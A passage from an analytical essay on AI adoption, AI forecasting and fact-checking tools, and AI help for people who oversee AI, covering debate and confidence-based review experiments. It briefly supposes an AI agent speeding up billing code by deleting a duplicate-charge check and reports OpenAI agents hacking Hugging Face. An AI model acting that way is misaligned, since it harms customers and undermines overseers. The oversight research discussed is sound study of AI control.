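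Use also differs between countries. Daepp and Slaughter (2026) note in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* that countries whose languages are common in AI training data have adopted AI at about twice the rate of others. Income, internet access and demographics explain much of this gap, but adoption is still about 20% lower than expected from these factors in countries whose main languages are poorly represented. In Daepp and Slaughter's own data, from Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, people in Asia and Africa used English far more than its share of speakers would suggest, particularly where models handled the local languages badly. People who must ask in a second language face an extra step, though better models should make it easier.

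It is less clear whether poorer countries are catching up. Chatterji and colleagues found higher growth rates in lower-income countries up to mid-2025. Daepp and Slaughter cite a Microsoft report that adoption grew twice as fast in richer countries in the second half of 2025. The two sources cover different products and periods, and they may also measure growth differently. If use rises from 5% to 10% in one country and from 30% to 40% in another, the first has the higher growth rate, but the second has gained twice as many users per head.

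### What people use it for

Over 70% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations, according to Chatterji and colleagues. In the four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, between 55% and 64% of conversations were personal, and the rest were split about evenly between work and coursework. Health and wellness was the largest single topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. These users were mostly young people who did paid tasks online, so they don't represent their countries, but people clearly do use AI for problems that matter to them.

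People also use AI to help them make decisions. Among the weekly users in Enock and Margetts' survey, 31% turned to a chatbot for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. Across health, law, elections and other public matters, 63–70% of all respondents trusted AI's information at least somewhat, though they trusted experts more and usually trusted search engines more as well. This level of trust makes people more likely to act on AI's advice, whether or not it is good.

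Schoolwork is an especially common use of AI in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter sorted 686,722 Copilot conversations from 54,841 repeat users in 227 countries and territories by purpose. Use for schooling was higher in countries with lower income per head (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean a perfectly consistent pattern), while leisure use was higher in richer ones (0.69). This is encouraging because research on the early internet had found that less advantaged people were more likely to use it for entertainment. But the pattern may arise partly because the first users in poor countries were mainly students.

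However, Daepp and Slaughter counted any conversation with questions that looked like a school assignment, which measures schoolwork rather than learning. A student who pasted in an exercise and copied the answer would count the same as one who asked why her own answer was wrong. Other classifications have a similar problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated "asking" for information from "doing", in which the user has the model perform a task. The Turkish students who kept typing "What is the answer?" were asking, at least grammatically, but they were using the chatbot to do the work for them.

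With that caution, there is little sign that ordinary users increasingly hand over tasks. In the four countries, the share of conversations in which people handed over a task stayed about the same over three years, and among long-term users it fell by 3 percentage points. Delegation is more common at work, and 56% of work-related ChatGPT messages ask the model to perform a task. The four-country data come only from ChatGPT histories up to February 2026, so they would not show whether people had begun to give larger jobs to separate AI agents.

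Some people use AI often but for few things. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (Kim, 2026) reports interviews with 55 low-income American students who were the first in their families to attend college. Fifteen were at Harvard and the rest at other colleges in the Boston area and New York. Nearly all used chatbots, mostly for coursework, but only two reported using more advanced tools, such as agents that write and run code. Several did not know such tools existed. Students of law, nursing and sociology often thought AI was mainly for people in technology.

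Kim calls this use "shallow", which describes the range of tools the students used, not how much they learned. Many asked the chatbot to explain concepts when their teachers weren't available, which is the kind of use an empowerment strategy is meant to encourage. A student who has an agent build a whole app might use AI more deeply in Kim's sense but learn less about programming. Kim also interviewed only three students from other backgrounds, too few to show that better-off students use AI differently.

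The interviews are more informative about why access had not led further. Some students overestimated how much they needed to know, and one said she was not a "tech person" and didn't understand the mathematics. Others couldn't tell the many products apart or had little time because of their jobs. An AI model could have answered most of their questions about where to begin. Most of the students were already using one for coursework, but perhaps they hadn't thought to ask it these questions, or doubted that the answers would be worth the trouble.

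### When help becomes delegation

AI makes the strongest remedies cheap, and these are the ones that leave the least for people to do. In the invented example of 1,000 people with a free course and an AI tutor, 135 acted on what they had learned and 81 kept the skill. Suppose the AI instead took over the three middle steps of persisting, asking well and recognising a good answer, and everything else stayed the same. The number who acted would be

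1,000 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 450

More than three times as many people would get the result. But they would have skipped the steps where they might have learned to get it themselves, so the number who kept the skill could fall well below 81.

Doing a step for people can raise their capability when the step is only an obstacle to something they then do themselves. The H&R Block families delegated the aid form without needing to become skilled at applying, and more of their children then spent two years in college, where they presumably learned a good deal.

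Such steps are harder to find when the aim is better judgement. A citizen deciding how to vote on a complicated proposal has to work out which facts matter, ask about them and weigh the answers. An AI could do all this for her, and would probably help many more people cast a well-informed vote than a reading list would. But judgement consists of these activities, so if the AI does them, she is mostly endorsing its conclusion.

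Penda tried to avoid this by letting the AI point out a problem and leaving the decision to the clinician, but clinicians often rejected good advice. Making red alerts binding would correct many of the mistakes the experts identified. But the experts also judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician who had to obey every alert could not have rejected those.

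## AI tools meant to improve human reasoning and decisions

Some people want AI to help with larger judgements than a clinician's, such as how fast to develop AI and which warnings about it to believe. They propose *epistemic tools*, which help people find out what is true or decide well. Many of the most detailed proposals come from Forethought, whose researchers expect that getting people to trust the right tools will eventually be harder than building them. The record of forecasting, fact-checking and AI conversations suggests their concern is justified.

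### Forethought's proposals

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some uses of AI could reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Besides epistemic tools, it recommends tools that help rivals cooperate, such as automated negotiators, and tools for particular dangers, such as AI that does safety research. It suggests that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now.

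Companies will probably build most useful tools eventually, so a charity might only bring one forward by a few months. Forethought thinks those months could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly. Suppose AI will be able to help design a new pathogen in March, and a tool to detect it will arrive in June. Speeding up the tool by four months would make it ready in February, before the threat. If the tool were due two years after the threat, the same four months would achieve much less.

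Early choices may also be hard to undo. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) points out that trust takes years to earn, so an organisation that starts now will have a longer track record when the big decisions come. He adds that nobody yet knows which side AI's answers will favour in many political disputes, so people might agree now that a method is reliable, before the losing side has a reason to reject it.

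Finnveden makes the case for AI tools that improve reasoning in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want a takeover but underestimate the danger. He says his estimate of the risk would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's guess, and it assumes that people would act on their beliefs.

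According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main obstacle to building AI tools for better reasoning two years ago was the quality of AI models, and now it is more often that nobody has done the work of building them. As AI takes over that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining difficulties will include judging whether a tool is any good and getting people to use it.

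Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for the public:

- notes that add context to misleading claims anywhere on the internet;
- a highlighter for misleading rhetoric;
- track records for public figures;
- tests of how honest and unbiased AI models are;
- a way to trace any claim back to its source.

Forethought says these tools do the most good if they reach many people, but concedes that most people "won't care enough to proactively seek them out". It suggests building them into websites and browsers that people already use, or giving them to experts whom others rely on. Many people similarly get better forecasts because of weather satellites, though almost nobody looks at the satellite data.

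Forethought also expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence. A politician who knows that every browser will flag a false statement may decide not to make it, which helps even voters who never read the flags. But the flags will deter him only if enough voters see them and care about them.

### AI forecasters

Forecasting tools are the easiest of these to test, because anyone can check a prediction once the outcome is known. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024.

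| Period | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The 2026 leads are small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. Which bots people use also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

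Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In July 2026, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems then took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In August, while the contest was still running, de Neufville withdrew the claim he had made a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a company that makes one of the bots.

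Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have matched them statistically. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says that in its work for clients, AI has not equalled them, but admits the sample is small.

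*The copier line* raises a different problem, which is that on some ForecastBench questions, entrants could have done about as well as the best forecasters by copying a price they were shown. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows how likely they think each one is. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it.

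AI forecasters are more useful where there is no market to copy. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used one to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

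### Whether decision-makers act on forecasts

Governments had accurate forecasts before AI and made little use of them. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. It closed after the agencies failed to find an office to take it over.

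To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). About 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics. For example, an analyst who has built a career on knowing one region gains little from a tool that makes that knowledge look less valuable. Interviewees also mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Only 8% blamed difficulty of use or lack of transparency.

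So the conversion chain mostly failed at wanting to know and at acting. AI makes forecasts much easier to get, but difficulty getting them was among the obstacles interviewees mentioned least. A strong public record could make more officials aware of how accurate the forecasts are, but it would not change what analysts get promoted for. All the interviewees knew about the forecasting programmes, and Samotin and colleagues found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting work, so this group may have been more willing than most officials to blame the bureaucracy rather than the forecasts.

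A former British Treasury adviser gives a similar account in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*. Senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. Developers of AI forecasting tools told the adviser that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. If advice contains a raw percentage, a minister's staff may send it back as too technical.

The adviser, who now runs a forecasting organisation, thinks numbers help most when two people in a meeting discover that their probability estimates are 40 percentage points apart. They then have to explain their reasons, which vague words like "likely" let them avoid. This would improve the decision even if neither was an especially good forecaster. An AI model could help by suggesting questions and asking each person for an estimate, but someone would still have to put the exercise on the agenda.

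People who do look at a forecast may only partly follow it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their answer. When they had recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first guess about a third of the weight. An official who expected a project to cost £40 million, and whose two AI advisers both said £70 million, would therefore settle on about £60 million. That is sensible if she has information the AI systems lack, but it makes the forecast worse if they are simply better at estimating costs. When getting advice took an extra step, some participants did not seek it.

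Unwelcome forecasts are especially easy to dismiss. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely America and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, a cause that gets much of his own movement's money and energy. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He kept his hopes, though he admits this is "a bad look", because he thought the question was too unlike the ones on which forecasters have proved themselves. He may be right, since by his account some AI experts have predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters did. But an official could give the same reason for dismissing almost any forecast she disliked.

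Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting did. He guesses that good forecasting habits helped, but not enough for outsiders who had them to outcompete experienced professionals, so the professionals felt little pressure to change. He thinks AI will eventually have so many other advantages that organisations will have strong reasons to switch to it. This is convincing for investment firms, which lose money when rivals predict better, but less so for ministries, which can ignore good forecasts for years without being replaced by a competitor.

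### Fact-checks and context notes

Context notes have a big advantage because readers see them without looking for them. On X, users can propose a note on a misleading post, and X shows the note to everyone if people with different political views rate it helpful. AI systems began writing some of these notes in 2025, though people still rate them. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note would cost between one and ten cents, a small amount for a post with thousands of readers.

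But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared publicly. Published notes often come late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that people reposted a post 46% less once it had a note. The reduction over the post's whole life was only about 12%, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in overall engagement with misleading posts when the system was introduced.

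Forethought suggests training AI to predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear sooner, before many people had rated it. If notes appeared early enough to cut reposts by 46% over a post's whole life, the reduction would be nearly four times that of the average note in Slaughter's study. However, some bad notes that human raters would have stopped would also appear.

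In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested how AI fact-checks affect belief in headlines. The AI model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did help. Those who saw the AI's verdicts became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

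The experiment used an early model, and a current one would make fewer such mistakes. But the experiment showed readers the model's verdicts without their having to ask, and people who are certain of a false belief would seldom ask for a fact-check.

### Conversations that change beliefs

Some of the most encouraging evidence concerns conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought facts could hardly change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group that talked to the AI about something else. The effect had not faded two months later.

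The AI could answer whatever each believer found most convincing, which a leaflet cannot do. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests the arguments mattered more than any special trust in machines.

But the researchers had supplied the early steps of the chain by recruiting and paying the participants, choosing the subject and telling the AI to change the participants' minds. Suppose 100 believers rate their confidence in a theory at 80 out of 100, and a conversation with the AI would lower it to 64. The average would fall by 16 points if all of them had the conversation, but by only 0.8 points if just five started one unprompted.

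A believer who did start such a conversation might also meet less resistance, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue with her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on economic choices in which the AI's advice disproportionately supported what the participant was already inclined to do.

People may also find an AI convincing without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI model, another person or nobody. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups. This was a hard test because how much to give depends on people's values as well as on facts.

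An AI that can talk people out of false beliefs might also talk them into new ones. Finnveden therefore proposes measuring how well a model persuades people of true things compared with how well it persuades them of anything. A developer could try to widen that gap, for example by training models to point out arguments that sound equally good for true and false conclusions.

### Tools for officials and tools for the public

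In another 2026 essay, Forethought distinguishes between raising the floor, by improving everyone's reasoning, and raising the ceiling, by improving the clearest thinking. It leaves open which matters more for good outcomes. If raising the ceiling matters more, low uptake is less of a problem. The same was true of libraries, which could increase a town's patents without noticeably changing its average resident.

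An AI forecaster for governments and AI companies needs few users. If 20 of 200 senior officials changed a decision because of it, it could affect a whole country, provided those 20 made the important decisions. Finnveden wants such work to start inside AI companies, which will have the best models and whose decisions he especially wants to be well informed. A few hundred people are also few enough to train and visit individually. The American prediction market shows that even such a small group may not act on good forecasts, but the obstacles were specific, and a determined agency head could have removed some of them.

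Tools for the public have to work for far more people, too many to visit individually. Context notes are the most promising because a platform can show them to every reader with a single decision. Conversations about conspiracy theories have a larger measured effect on belief, but they need several minutes of each believer's attention. A platform could offer such a conversation beside a misleading post, though most people would probably scroll past.

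One commenter on Forethought's essay argued that most of the task may be getting more people to *try* to understand things accurately. The commenter suggested that people who feel threatened often say and believe what shows loyalty to their side. A better fact-checker does little for such a person, who may already know that her side is exaggerating.

### Trust, dependence and unequal advantage

Wider use is only good if the tools are good. Forethought warns of *trust lock-in*, in which people trust a tool because many others use it, and use it because they trust it. A mediocre early tool could stay dominant for years this way, especially if it recommended itself over its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could build an adviser that only looked neutral. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, imagines AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely. Finnveden worries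 that people will ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct.

Forethought replies that some tool will be first anyway, and that if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, less careful people will get the advantage. It also wants tools to be open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Most users would never read an audit, but a few competent auditors could be enough if the public listened to them.

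This reply is stronger for tools whose accuracy can be checked. A careful developer can show that an AI forecaster works by publishing its scores. But nobody has an answer key for moral or philosophical advice, and an AI trained on what users find helpful may learn to be persuasive instead of right. A developer who rushes to release such a tool first could just end up misleading people sooner.

Good tools could also widen inequalities. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. Forethought fears that whoever has the best tools could use the money or political influence they gain to stay ahead. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. That would equalise access, but a well-staffed ministry would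 probably still use the tools more than a small opposition party.

Dependence could make lock-in worse, because people who have lost the skill to judge an AI's answers are less able to leave a bad tool for a better one.

### Losing influence despite good advice

A more basic objection is that good judgement may stop giving people much power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each step may look reasonable, since a company that refuses to automate will lose business to competitors that automate.

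Good advisers do not restore lost bargaining power. Suppose a country's workers once paid most of its taxes, and AI companies now pay them. An excellent AI adviser could tell the workers exactly which new law will harm them. But if they go on strike, the government loses little revenue and the factories keep running without them.

Finnveden adds that people may stop bothering to reason well. Until now, people and groups with badly mistaken beliefs have tended to lose money, wars or elections. If AI makes all the decisions that matter, people can believe almost anything without losing influence. He is unsure how much this pressure has mattered in the past.

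Forethought hopes that forecasting and planning tools will help people see gradual disempowerment coming early enough to steer away from it, presumably while they still have votes and jobs to bargain with. But people can foresee a loss and still be unable to stop it, because each company and country gains by automating regardless of what the others do. They would also need a way to agree on limits and check that everyone was keeping to them. Forethought proposes tools for negotiating and verifying treaties to help with such problems, and only a few governments would need to use them.

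### Delegation and early adoption

People often ignore or misuse good advice, as doctors did in the diagnostic trials, so it may be better to let AI make more of the decisions. An AI can also do in seconds what takes a committee weeks. Finnveden notes that delegation could spread the benefits of good judgement more equally, since people would not have to reason well themselves. Forethought expects AI reasoning to eventually affect outcomes more than human reasoning does. On that view, making AI trustworthy matters more than persuading people to consult it.

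This argument is strongest where people can check AI's record. The Metaculus contests include questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, whose answers are known within months. Forethought is most concerned with decisions such as how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, where a mistake might not become clear for decades, if ever. A forecast also leaves people to decide which outcome they want.

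For some of these harder cases, Finnveden suggests using questions that resolve within a year to learn which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, because forecasts further ahead provide too few results to train on. Some tests would check whether users notice when an AI tries to mislead them. If they usually don't, nobody should rely on their ability to check the AI's advice about the next 30 years. These tests would be valuable whether people planned to follow AI advice or let the AI decide.

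Forethought proposes raising adoption by getting early versions of AI tools into use even before they are very good, so that people become familiar with them and developers learn what users need. Finnveden wants forecasting services to work with important institutions as soon as the services are useful, or even earlier.

The American prediction market failed despite ten years of early use, so a tool needs more than an early start. It also needs an office responsible for it and managers who want its answers. This kind of work may be badly underfunded. The former Treasury adviser says that the Bank of England and a training team covering 50,000 British officials wanted workshops on better forecasting, but that nobody would fund them. Funders did spend tens of millions of dollars on forecasting platforms and research that few decision-makers read. The adviser would benefit from funding for workshops,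 though, and officials who attend one may not change how they make decisions.

A government could test whether policy teams need help using AI forecasts by giving every team an AI forecaster and assigning a random half of them a colleague whose job is to bring the forecasts to meetings. If the teams with that colleague changed more of their plans and the changes turned out well, that would be much better evidence for early adoption work than another forecasting tournament win.

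## AI assistance for people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems often have to use AI tools as part of their job, whereas a ministry can ignore an AI forecaster for years. These overseers include the raters whose verdicts companies use to train models, the engineers who review what AI agents have done, and the outside evaluators who examine companies' safety claims. They are few, and their employers can select, train and pay them. This largely solves the problems of starting and persisting, the steps at which most users of free courses drop out. Recognising a correct answer becomes the hard step, because overseers increasingly have to check work they could not have done themselves.

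### What an overseer has to do

An overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, judge how serious it is and intervene. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its billing software, and the agent does so partly by deleting a check for duplicate charges. The engineer who reviews the work has to notice the deletion among 2,000 changed lines and understand what the check was for. She then has to judge whether customers could now be charged twice and, if so, block the change, even if her manager has promised it for that afternoon.

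A second AI can do little about the engineer's manager, but it can read all 2,000 lines, point to the deletion and explain it. It can also give a verdict, though the engineer may adopt it whether or not it is right.

Overseers already need this kind of help. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one contractor investigated what the agents had done for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, which gave them more AI output to check.

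### Critiques and debate, 2022 to 2024

One early idea was to have a model criticise an answer and let a person decide whether the criticism was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in code in 2024, though the models also invented problems. The best-known critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

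In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not need to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters or advisers could read. Guessing would have been right half the time.

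| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with a debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| AI models | 78% | 80% |

Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, but less often when a human opponent argued against them. Adding an opponent did not help when the debaters were AI models, at least partly because the models of 2023 were bad at defending a wrong answer. Results also varied by judge, and the better half of the judges all scored at least 90% on the human debates.

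A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that AI debaters did help human judges more than a single AI adviser did. Judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. An overseer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

In both experiments the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, so their arguments gave the judge new information. An engineer reviewing code can usually open the file herself, but her difficulty is understanding it. In experiments without hidden information, debate has on the whole done no better than letting the judge answer alone.

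### Debate with current models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), and wrote pairs of claims about each, one true and one false. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each claim, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

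Judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate, which is worse than guessing, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment, reached a similar result for claims about COVID-19 and also found that a single adviser could make people more confident in answers that were still wrong.

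Debate improved judges' accuracy, but they still chose the false claim in more than two cases out of five. Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy less well than in 2024. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right only 74% of the time.

Taking a vote among several judges helped somewhat more. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, groups went from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting works because one judge's mistake can cancel another's, so it helps less if everyone makes the same mistake, which AI help may cause. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a scientific paper and gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence, but a company that shows one critique to ten reviewers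 may get the equivalent of only a few independent opinions.

Carro and colleagues also put the same questions to five AI models weaker than the debaters, without any debate, and these models were right 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison is unfair to the human judges, whom the researchers had selected partly for their false beliefs. Still, anyone who only wanted the answers would have done better to ask one of the models. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody can be sure that the AI is right or honest, but researchers test it on questions with known answers so that they can score the results.

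### Dividing the work by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people and AI together did better than either alone. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, studied the ordinary oversight job of checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

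The AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

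Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. Showing them only the search results and quotations did help. It raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower accuracy where the verdict was wrong. People who read a relevant quotation still have to decide what it shows, but they may skip that step when they read a persuasive explanation, a risk that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as being "spoon-fed".

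With this evidence and a majority vote, people got 84.5% of the difficult sentences right, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The table shows this result alongside the debate experiment.

| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 85–93% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51% | 85–93% | 49% |
| Jain and colleagues, divided by confidence | 75% (81% by majority vote) | 88% | 89% |
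| Jain and colleagues, divided by confidence, with evidence | 75% (81% by majority vote) | 88% | 91% |

The last two rows are an exception to the usual finding that human-AI pairs do worse than the better partner alone. Jain and colleagues avoided this by asking people only about cases where they were likely to do better than the AI.

This method is limited because no person checked the sentences where the AI was confident. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of those 1,638 sentences, so even perfect human answers on the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. In the best version of the system, the AI's confident errors made up roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes.

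The kind of help that worked also changed as raters gained experience. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, though some of the weaker raters may have left. For these more experienced raters, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An employer that tests an AI assistant on new staff and then keeps using it for years could therefore make its experienced staff less accurate.

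### A reviewer and her AI assistant

Suppose that the engineer who reviews AI-written code catches 40% of the errors when she works alone. Her employer then gives her an AI that flags 90% of them. She accepts half of the correct flags and dismisses the others as false alarms. Because she now relies on the flags, her attention drops elsewhere, and she catches only 20% of the errors that the AI misses. The share she catches is

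0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47

The AI flags 90% of the errors, but she and the AI together stop 47%, only seven percentage points more than she stopped without it. The next table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| She catches 40% of unflagged errors instead of 20% | 49% |
| The AI flags 99% of errors instead of 90% | 50% |
| She accepts 80% of correct flags instead of 50% | 74% |

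An AI that misses a tenth as many errors would add less than three percentage points. Developers will work on the flagging rate because they can improve it without studying reviewers, but almost all of the possible gain would come from improving how the reviewer responds to flags.

If she accepted every flag, she and the AI would together catch 92% of the errors. Whether she should depends on the number of false alarms. Say that 100 of 1,000 changes contain an error and that the AI also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of its 180 flags are then wrong. If she can't tell which, accepting half of them is no better than choosing at random, and she sends back 45 faulty changes and 45 sound ones. Accepting all of them would stop 45 more errors and delay 45 more sound changes. That is worthwhile if a billing error does more harm than a delay, as it probably does.

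She would do better still by learning to tell correct flags from false ones. If she accepted 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones, she would stop 74 errors, counting the two she finds unprompted, and delay only 18 sound changes. The goal is therefore to widen the gap between how often she accepts correct flags and how often she accepts false ones. A manager who only tells her to trust the AI more will raise both rates.

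False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 changes contain an error and the AI is as accurate as before, it will correctly flag nine changes and wrongly flag 99, so only one flag in twelve will be correct. After checking that many false alarms, a reviewer will probably start to dismiss flags unread, much as the Kenyan clinicians learned to ignore red alerts. Reviewers therefore can't tell much about an AI's value to them from a claim that it "catches 90% of errors" unless they also know its false-alarm rate and how often errors occur.

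### Where checking is cheap

The reviewer's problem nearly disappears if the AI gives her a quick way to check each flag. Its report of a possible double charge might be wrong, but if it includes a test in which a customer is charged twice, she can run the test in seconds and see the error herself.

The clearest example is in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step of a proof written in its language. A mathematician can accept a proof that passes without following the argument or trusting the AI that produced it. She still has to make sure that the checker verified the theorem she wanted. Suppose she asks for a proof that a program sorts any list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. She has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain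 the same items as the input. She therefore needs her expertise to get the statement right rather than to judge the proof, and reading a page of definitions is usually much easier than reading a long proof.

Ordinary software tests are less conclusive, because they cover only the situations someone thought of. And no test exists for many questions about AI. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). An AI assistant could have redone the calculations in minutes,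 but someone would still have had to decide which analysis to believe.

### Rules that require a human in the loop

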